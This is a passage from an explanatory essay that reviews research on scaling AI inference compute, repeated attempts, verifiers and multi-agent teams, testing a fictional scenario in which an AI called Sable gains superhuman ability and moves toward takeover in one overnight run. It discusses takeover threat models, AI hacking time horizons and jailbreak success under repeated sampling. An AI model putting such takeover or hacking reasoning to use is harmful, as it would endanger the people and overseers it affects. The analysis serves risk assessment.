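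OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord estimates that the inference chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute, over which accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. He finds the same pattern for several other reasoning models and benchmarks, though some level off early or rise more slowly. He interprets the straight line as the middle of an S-shaped curve.

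These charts are relevant to Arnold's comparison between parallel scaling and chain of thought. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 12% on the 2024 exam, and o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Ord thinks most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from longer chains of thought, which reinforcement learning had made worthwhile. The improvement looked like a jump to the public, but accuracy also rose smoothly during training, so OpenAI's researchers could see the new ability develop. If training copies to work together also produces smooth gains, the developer should be able to see that ability develop too.

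OpenAI's next model, o3, produced a more dramatic result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver works out a hidden rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested a preview of o3 on 100 private puzzles with two amounts of compute (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

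| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

o3's larger run used about 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. In both runs o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra 11.8 points came from more attempts rather than longer reasoning, and the result measures parallel scaling. The gain was about 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute. ARC Prize noted that a person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

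ARC Prize called o3 a step-function increase in AI capabilities. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o appeared even in the o3 run that used less compute, and ARC Prize wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested how much this helped.

OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. The Decoder reported that it scored 53% at medium effort. At high effort, it failed to answer so many puzzles that ARC Prize advised against quoting the scores. The benchmark was already becoming too easy in 2024, when a large collection of programs that used little compute could together score 81% on its private puzzles. ARC Prize has since moved on to harder successors.

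### Bigger budgets for longer tasks

Later tests have used agents, models that work in many steps with tools such as a command line. Agents can spend far more tokens on a task than o1 spent on an exam question. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported such tests in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026). AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents unusually large token budgets for hacking exercises, with AISI allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

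The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, many of which had levelled off early. The attempts were fairly cheap, costing around $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

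The widest comparison so far is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), by AISI researchers. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model had five attempts at every task, with and without being told whether its answers were correct. Within an attempt, a model could submit an answer, think again and submit another. When its working grew too long, it replaced the earlier part with a summary and carried on.

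The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the largest one tested. Dividing that gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget gives a slope, which makes it easier to compare benchmarks tested over different budget ranges.

| Benchmark | Tokens per attempt | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Still rising at the largest budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Most newer models |
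| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | A few models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | Some models |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

The slopes are rough estimates. McFadyen and colleagues used only twelve FrontierMath problems, so each problem is worth more than 8 points, and the models differed widely in how much they gained. The TerminalBench slope is based on an increase of barely a third. But the contrast with HealthBench, where using 600 times as many tokens hardly improved scores, is too large to be noise.

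AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. A small experiment in *Interaction Scaling* (2026) supports this. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. When the model could only reason, raising its budget from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens raised its score from 60% to 73%. When it could get feedback and try again, the same increase raised its score from 58% to 93%. With 20,000 tokens and feedback it solved nearly every task, while reasoning alone levelled off well below that.

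Even for agents, more tokens sometimes improve performance very little. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget gave one model almost no improvement on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, although the model regularly ran out of tokens. *OpenRUA* (2026) tests models that control robots and finds that more interaction and more reasoning effort both help, with diminishing returns over the range tested.

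Percentage scores stop at 100, so they aren't much use for measuring the effect of very large increases in compute. AISI therefore also measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours, at 80% reliability. A company that tested a model only at the smaller budget would badly underestimate what it could do at the larger one.

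In that example, twenty times the tokens gives seven times the horizon. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures time horizons for software tasks, notes that returns to spending sometimes follow a power law. In a power law, each 1% increase in spending brings the same percentage improvement, called the *elasticity*. If AISI's two estimates lie on such a curve, its elasticity is about 0.65, because 20 to the power of 0.65 is 7. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget rose from 2 million tokens to 10 million, according to The Decoder, which gives an elasticity of 0.76. Both figures are below 1, so the horizon grows by a smaller percentage than the token budget.

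The 14-hour estimate deserves some caution because it is slightly longer than AISI's longest test task, which would take an expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). AISI also has few human timings for its longest tasks.

A mundane explanation for much of the growth in horizons is that bigger jobs take more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that an AI, like a person, needs longer to write a large program than a small one. As long as its costs stay a constant fraction of a human's, extra tokens needn't mean that it is thinking harder. AISI's data fits this quite well. Across almost 300 software and hacking tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt rise roughly in line with the time a person would need.

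Researchers disagree about whether newer models gain more from extra inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from each tenfold increase on hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, with little change on the other three benchmarks they compared. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, found no consistent trend in the gain per token, but did find that newer models start higher and can use more tokens before their performance levels off.

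If AISI is right, a developer can't safely predict a new model's performance from how fast the old model's performance rose with inference compute, and has to measure each model separately.

### When more thinking makes answers worse

The curves from McFadyen and colleagues can't go down, because an attempt counts as a success once any of its submissions is correct, even if the model later changes its answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission from attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then abandoned them.

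*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) searched for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. The models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks however long they reasoned, so the researchers built five main tasks designed to mislead them. One adds irrelevant details to a very simple counting question, and a model that reasons for longer may start trying to use those details.

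This kind of problem can come from training, and better training can then remove it. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained audio model did far worse when it reasoned for longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer fixed this, and accuracy rose to 77.1%. But the best chains of thought were only 35 to 40 tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning that lasts all night.

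For a run like Sable's, inverse scaling is mainly a reason not to assume that capability will keep rising with compute. An AI that makes a mistake early in a long task may spend the rest of the night building on it. But the tasks that show this effect most clearly are artificial, and a developer about to spend millions on a run would presumably have trained its model to avoid it.

### Whether any curve shows a break

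The Sable story depends on a sudden jump at large budgets, and none of these curves shows one. Where the curves depart from a straight line at the largest budgets, they fall below it. MIRI's study found this levelling off in models from every period it examined.

Returns can be much better at the low end of the compute range. In a reply to the Redwood post, Ord pointed out that some models' horizons at first grow far faster than their compute, and estimated by eye that the elasticity was 5 or more for some of them. With an elasticity of 5, doubling the compute makes the horizon 32 times as long.

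This is the closest thing to a sudden jump in the published measurements, but it happens at very small token budgets. A model with so few tokens runs out before it can finish anything, so a few more make a big difference. Galvanic would have passed through this range in its smallest tests, long before it booked 200,000 GPUs for the night.

Sudden changes are also common on individual tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026) that a smooth average is made up of many S-shaped curves. The number of tokens a model needs for any one task varies fairly little between attempts. The model therefore nearly always fails when its token budget is too small, and its chance of success climbs steeply over quite a narrow range of budgets.

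Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and each tenfold increase in budget lets a model solve ten more. The average score then rises at a nearly steady rate, by 10 points each time, while any single task goes from almost impossible to fairly reliable over a small range of budgets. A real example from AISI is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

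So Galvanic could have had a smooth mathematics curve and still been surprised by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The curve would have shown how much harder the problems Sable could solve became with each increase in compute. To predict the proof, the engineers would also have needed to know how hard the hypothesis was to prove, and nobody knows that about an unsolved problem. This makes the surprise in the book easier to believe, but not Sable's broad superiority, which requires many abilities to rise above their trends on the same night.

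The largest jumps in AISI's results have come from new models, not from bigger token budgets. In May 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded its previous trend, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes another jump, on a simulated network with stronger defences and no planted weakness. Both models broke in on every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

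The missing break doesn't prove that there can't be one, partly because the tests are far smaller than Sable's run. AISI has tested up to about 100 million tokens, and a model has used up to 1 billion on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Sable produces 1.15 trillion vectors, over a thousand times the MirrorCode maximum.

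The other reason is that Sable learns permanently from what it does, and the tested models don't. Training can move a model's plateau. In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), the writer Gwern argues that a company can use a model's successful answers to train a better one, which then makes better use of its inference compute. If a system did this continuously during a run, its developer couldn't use a fixed model's curve to predict where the system would level off. Today's measurements are therefore good evidence about the kind of model tested, but weaker evidence about Sable.

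### Trading training compute for inference compute

Another way to judge a large run is by how much extra training would have given the same improvement. The best-known measurement comes from Andy Jones, who in 2021 trained programs to play Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. A program can play better if it gets more training or if it searches more possible moves before each turn. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search.

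The trade-off seems to be worse for language models. MIRI's study found that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to perform as well. That is close to an earlier estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. Ord uses a rounder figure, based on Jones and Epoch, in which 1,000 times more inference compute matches 100 times more training compute. To match the same increase in training, MIRI's rate would require about 630 times more inference compute, and Jones's would require 225 times more.

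Ord also points out that OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute for each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. So 1,000 times as much inference compute would be worth about one generation. The three rates imply that 10,000 times as much inference compute is equivalent to between 460 and 2,500 times as much training compute, or between 1.3 and 1.7 generations. That would be a big improvement to get overnight, given that GPT-4 was one generation ahead of GPT-3.

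But an exchange rate between training and inference compute only holds while both still help. Gwern, drawing on Jones, compares search during use to "a stimulant drug that juices your score immediately, but asymptotes hard". As early as the 1960s, computers could search more chess positions than a grandmaster, but they still lost because they searched the wrong ones. The remedy was a better player rather than a longer search. The rate also varies between tasks. In MIRI's data, larger models got more out of each token on long, hard tasks, while smaller ones did comparatively well on easy tasks.

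*OpenRUA* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 completed 24% of the robot tasks at $93.30 per success, while Claude Fable 5.1 completed 75% at $11.20 per success. Fable 5.1's tokens cost more, but it needed far fewer steps. Sonnet 5 might not have matched Fable 5.1's results with any amount of inference.

### What 10,000 times more compute would buy

The company in the invented example at the start gained 40 points by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. Measured slopes allow a rough check of that gain. On a log-linear curve, a 10,000-fold increase adds four times as many points as a tenfold increase. That would be about 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 47 on FrontierMath. But the six models already averaged about 62% on FrontierMath with 10 million tokens, so another 47 points would take them to 109%, and the curve must flatten before that.

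Time horizons have no such ceiling. If a model has a 14-hour horizon with a budget of 50 million tokens, and the elasticity stays at 0.65, then 10,000 times as many tokens would make the horizon about 400 times longer. That is around 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by an expert. The budget would be 500 billion tokens, a little under half the number of vectors that Sable produces. Since AISI's most expensive attempts cost less than $60, this budget might cost about $600,000 at most.

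An AI that could do three years of an expert hacker's work in one go would be very dangerous. This calculation reaches that level by extending a curve that AISI has already published, without assuming a break in it. That is a huge extrapolation from two estimates, and most of the measured curves would have flattened long before that point. But a company planning such a run would be foolish to rule out such a result.

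However, it could not get there overnight with a single copy. At 100 tokens a second, the speed of each Galvanic GPU, writing 500 billion tokens would take about 158 years. An agent's budget also includes text that it only rereads, which takes much less time, but even if it wrote just one token in every hundred, the work would take more than a year and a half. To use that much compute in sixteen hours, a company would have to run a great many copies at once, and the gain would depend on what the copies could achieve together.

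## Why parallel attempts help, and where they stop helping

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and let each work alone. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Researchers call this chance *coverage*, or pass@k.

If *p* is 0.0001, a hundred attempts have about a 1% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance. A company that tried a hundred copies in the afternoon would almost certainly see only failures. If it ran 10,000 overnight, it would probably have a solution in the morning, and the model would seem to have gained an ability even though it hadn't changed.

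Sudden successes on single problems produce a smooth average across problems, as they do with larger token budgets. The last column of this table covers five invented problems, with success rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in 100,000.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage of the problem with *p* = 0.0001 | Average coverage of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 15% |
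| 100 | 1% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 75% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 93% |

The average rises by about 20 points with nearly every tenfold increase in attempts. But someone who followed only the fourth problem would report a breakthrough between 1,000 and 100,000 attempts.

### Coverage in real models

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured coverage on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to real software, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

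Many of their curves are close to straight lines when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale. But the Pythia family of small models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Extra copies are useless if *p* is zero, and practically useless if it is one in a billion.

The average success rate rises slowly and steadily, whereas the formula for a single problem implies a much faster rise. With *p* at 0.01, the chance that every attempt fails halves with every 69 attempts and is negligible after a thousand. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual problems follow the formula. The average rises more slowly because the problems vary in difficulty. After a thousand attempts, the easy ones have been solved, and those that remain have very small values of *p*.

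If there are enough of these hard problems, the share still unsolved eventually shrinks as a power law, in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ for some constant *b*. If *b* is 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens only if the density of problems near *p* = 0 also follows a power law, proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹.

They also explained an exception. In tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its safety rules, repeated attempts against one version of Llama 3 succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every harmful request in the test succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no very hard cases slowed the average. The success rate can therefore rise unusually fast because of which problems were chosen, without any change in how the attempts work.

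Differences in difficulty between problems also make it easy to overestimate how much a few extra attempts will help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would reach 96% coverage, but they reach only 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helps less than one might hope, since the two often fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, for example, have a correlation of 0.80 across problems.

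A developer can estimate the spread of success rates across problems from a modest number of attempts and use it to forecast coverage in a bigger run. In tests on simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues' method needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute than fitting a curve directly. But the method has to assume a shape for the hardest part of the distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that *n* attempts per problem determine only *n* summary numbers of that distribution, however many problems there are. Suppose a model fails all its hundred attempts on 30% of problems. If those problems are impossible for it, coverage will stay at 70% however many attempts it makes. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving each one per attempt, the first hundred attempts would look much the same, but 100,000 attempts would solve nearly all of them.

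So independent attempts can surprise a company that has run only small trials, especially on a single famous problem. A success rate too low for those trials to detect is enough to cause this, even without a break in the curve.

Newer models still gain from repeated attempts. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that going from one attempt to five on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, adds 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

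### Finding the right attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. To benefit from it, a company needs a *verifier*, meaning anything that can tell a correct attempt from a wrong one, or at least some rule for choosing between attempts.

Of these rules, majority voting takes the least compute. The system submits whichever answer the copies gave most often. This works well when mistakes are scattered, since a correct answer that appears in only 20% of attempts can still win if no wrong answer is as common. But if 20% of attempts give the correct answer and 30% give the same wrong one, a single attempt would be right 20% of the time, while a vote among 10,000 would almost always be wrong.

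Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of attempts grows, the answer that wins the vote converges on the model's most common answer. The accuracy of voting therefore levels off at the share of problems on which that answer is correct, however many more attempts are made. Bay and Yearick, like Brown and colleagues, compared coverage with the accuracy of the chosen answers.

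| Benchmark and model | Attempts | Coverage | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 98% | 41% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 88% | 45% |

In the last row, voting had almost stopped improving by 64 attempts. In the MATH row, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage by more than 15 points, but no selection method gained more than 0.9 points.

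Voting can lower accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that it made small models worse on most of the hard science problems tested. Even choosing the best number of votes for each problem, from 1 to 64, would have raised accuracy by only about 10 to 14 points over a single attempt. Voting also doesn't work for long proofs or computer programs, because two correct ones are rarely identical.

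A language model can also judge the attempts. Brown and colleagues tried a reward model, which is trained to score answers, and its accuracy levelled off at around 100 attempts. Buvanesh and colleagues had two small models judge their own work, choosing among 128 attempts at mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. Their best method repeatedly scored small random groups of attempts side by side and averaged the scores. It beat earlier methods by up to 7 points but still averaged 14.3 points below coverage.

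They traced the gap to two kinds of error. A judge can be inconsistent, picking the right answer one time and the wrong one the next, and repetition averages this out. It can also be biased. If it picks a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, asking it a thousand times makes the mistake almost certain. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough compute, bias accounts for 91 to 99% of the remaining errors.

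Other judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, so consulting them helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models whose mistakes overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

For programs, the usual verifier is a set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry until their code passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran the code through stricter ones. The weaker the model, the more often its passing code was wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some of the models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often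 below ten.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for this limit. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability *p*, that the verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and that the system submits one of the accepted attempts at random. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and accepted with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). After *k* attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ). As *k* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance approaches but never exceeds *a*/*s*, the share of accepted attempts that are correct.

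The formula gives especially poor results when successes are rare. This table applies it to the problem with *p* = 0.0001, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct attempt.

| Wrong attempts that the verifier accepts | Success with 10,000 attempts | Success with 200,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 43% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1% |

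A verifier that is right 99% of the time is almost worthless here, because it will have accepted about a hundred wrong attempts by the time the correct one turns up. The verifier's error rate generally has to be well below the model's success rate. An imperfect verifier does little damage when there are few attempts, so a company that extrapolated from small runs would expect too much from a large one.

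Proof checkers come closest to the top row. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean, so a company can run as many attempts as it can afford and keep one that passes. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports a model that solved 48 problems from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem, 59 with 64 attempts, and 93 with 2,048. The first doubling added 11 problems, and the next five added an average of about 7 each. *OProver* (2026), which describes another system that uses Lean, also found that each doubling of the budget helped less than the one before, though the gains lasted longer on PutnamBench than on easier benchmarks.

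Even with Lean, someone has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, ran an AI system on a library of formal conjectures and got short disproofs of several. One of these was the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved. The disproof was possible because the library's version was missing a hypothesis.

Sable's mathematics is therefore close to the ideal case for parallel attempts. If one copy in 100,000 would find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 200,000 copies would probably produce one, and Lean could identify it. Some parts of a takeover can also be checked, since a hacker can often see whether an attack has worked. Independent copies would add far less to manipulation and long-term planning, because nobody can test 200,000 ways of manipulating a person and keep the best one, or check most long-term plans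 without carrying them out.

### Work that has to happen in order

Copies can also divide a job instead of each attempting all of it. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described the basic limit on how much faster this can make the job. If a share *q* of the work can be divided among *N* machines and the rest has to happen in order, the job goes 1 / ((1 − *q*) + *q*/*N*) times as fast as on one machine.

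Suppose a project would take one copy 1,000 hours, and 95% of the work can be divided. With 100 copies, the divisible part takes 9.5 hours and the rest still takes 50, so the project takes 59.5 hours and goes about 17 times as fast. With 200,000 copies, it takes 50 hours and goes 20 times as fast. The additional 199,900 copies save only 9.5 hours. To finish within Sable's sixteen-hour night, at least 98.4% of the work would have to be divisible. The formula also leaves out the time the copies would spend coordinating.

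The usual reply, which the computer scientist John Gustafson made in 1988, is that people with more machines take on bigger jobs, which are often easier to divide. An AI with 200,000 copies might look for weaknesses in 200,000 programs instead of one. That could be extremely dangerous, but the gain would be in how much the AI gets done, and a company could predict it by multiplying one copy's output by the number of copies. The AI still couldn't find a weakness too subtle for a single copy.

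Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that extra parallel computation is not enough for many important problems, including mathematical reasoning, because some steps have to happen in order. They compare easy Sudoku puzzles, where several people could fill in different squares at once, with hard ones, where each square depends on the others and extra people would mostly have to wait.

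Their argument uses the theory of computational complexity. Adding up a million numbers takes one person a million steps, but a crowd can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it can be sped up like this, with the number of processors growing only as a polynomial of the problem's size and the number of rounds only as a power of its logarithm. They call all other problems inherently serial. Working out the output of a large electronic circuit, in which each component needs the results of earlier ones, is a typical candidate for a serial problem. Extra machines can save some time on such a problem, but the number needed may grow exponentially.

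A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps per token. A chain of thought adds more steps, which lets the model solve problems it can't solve when it answers immediately. Running more copies in parallel does not lengthen any copy's chain of thought.

Nobody has proved that inherently serial problems exist, although most computer scientists believe they do. The theory also concerns worst cases, so many practical examples of a serial problem may have shortcuts, or approximate solutions that are good enough. Liu and colleagues add that for even harder problems, where the solver has to search through exponentially many possibilities, the total amount of computation matters more than its order. Searching for a proof can be one of these problems, which may be why parallel attempts do so well there.

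In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) built a task that makes the difference easy to measure. A model gets a shuffled list of the links in a maze and has to identify which of two exits connects to the entrance. In the simplest version, the maze consists of two separate paths. In their simplified model of reasoning, a chain that examines fewer than about half of the points on a path has exactly a 50% chance of being right. Such a chain provides no information about the answer, so a vote among any number of them also has a 50% chance of being right.

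In another version, the path splits at each junction into a short route and a long one, with dead ends along the way. A small model that had learned only to write down the shortest path couldn't look ahead, so it guessed. With *d* junctions, its chance of guessing right was 1 in 3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹, or 1 in 768 for five junctions. A model that had learned to explore and backtrack solved those mazes every time in a single, longer attempt. By the same formula, the first model's chance of guessing right with ten junctions would be 1 in 786,432, so 200,000 copies with a perfect verifier would succeed only 22% of the time.

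These mazes are meant to favour long chains, and Mirtaheri and colleagues say that their results apply only to tasks of this kind. They also found that once the chains were long enough, running more chains was a better use of compute than making them longer.

Tests on ordinary mathematics also favor one longer chain over several parallel ones, though by a smaller margin. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck found that voting among several chains was almost always worse than writing one longer chain with the same total number of tokens. Voting still sometimes improved accuracy by more than 10%.

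Moalla and colleagues' system keeps one attempt going for as long as the budget allows. When Lean rejects a proof, the model summarises what it has learned and carries on. With GPT-5.5, the system solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems in a single run each. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 89% of them. Another team's simple baseline with the same model solved 54.5% of a smaller set in 32 attempts. Some of the difference comes from better tools, because Moalla and colleagues also gave the model a more efficient way to work with Lean.

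Fresh attempts closed most of the remaining gaps on other benchmarks, but on five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, extending one attempt could cost less than starting again. One of the successful proofs took 95 hours of active work, nearly six times as long as Sable's night. If most of those hours depended on earlier ones, running more copies could not have produced the same proof by morning.

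### What the published parallel scaling law measures

In the parallel scaling law that Chen and colleagues published, all the streams predict the same next token, so the law doesn't cover repeated attempts or a division of labour. The streams differ only in a learned prefix, a set of numbers that makes the model process the text slightly differently. A small extra network sets how much weight each prediction gets. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of varying the input and combining the results, but the choice mattered little compared with the number of streams.

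Running *P* streams helps about as much as increasing parameters in proportion to log *P*, but the gain was smaller for general text than for code. On general knowledge and language tests, eight streams raised the largest model's average score from 57.2% to 59.6%, less than half the gain on coding tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that extra computation mainly helps reasoning, while extra parameters mainly help memory.

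Their theory also gives a reason to doubt that the logarithmic growth would continue to 200,000 streams. If the errors of *P* streams have a correlation of *r*, the avoidable part of the prediction error is multiplied by (1 + (*P* − 1)*r*) / *P*. With *r* at 0.5, two streams would reduce it to 75% of its original size, eight to 56% and 200,000 to 50%. The gain could continue only if the errors became less correlated as the number of streams grew. The experiments stop at eight streams, so they can't show whether this would happen.

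A gain proportional to log *P* can still be worth having, because the extra streams add little memory use or delay. The streams all use the same weights, and a chip generating text for one user spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, going to eight streams increased memory use by 22 times less and delay by 6 times less than enlarging the model to reach the same performance would have.

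The method has little in common with Sable's apart from the name. A developer has to train the model to use the streams, but a short final stage of training is enough. The developer can then change the number of streams without retraining the rest of the model. More streams improve each token a little, as a larger model would, but they don't add steps to the chain of thought. Unlike Sable's strands, the streams have no separate discoveries to share, because they merge at every token.

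## Systems in which parallel copies share their work

For 200,000 copies to think as one mind, each must be able to use what the others find while they are all still working. Researchers have tried to make this possible by having copies send each other messages or read each other's working memory. Sable also reasons in vectors and learns as it goes, and both abilities exist today in limited form.

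### Teams that send messages

The agents in most multi-agent systems communicate in ordinary text. One agent, the orchestrator, may divide up the task and combine the results, or the agents may debate as equals.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team: agents whose separate outputs the system simply joins, agents under an orchestrator, debating peers, and a hybrid of the last two. It covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total compute budget as the single agent. The last two columns of the table give the change relative to the single agent's success rate.

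| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They did best on financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team divided this work among several agents, one of which checked an inventory that all of them could already see. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent that already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

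These losses are weaker evidence about Sable than they look, because Galvanic adds machines, whereas Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among more agents. The budget was also small, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial, while AISI has allowed 50 million for a single hacking task. A team that runs out of tokens because its agents send each other too many messages might do well with 10,000 times the budget.

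But coordination gets harder as teams grow. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents, and debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. The total number of turns was proportional to (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 for *n* agents. At that rate, doubling a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3, so each agent takes about 1.65 times as many.

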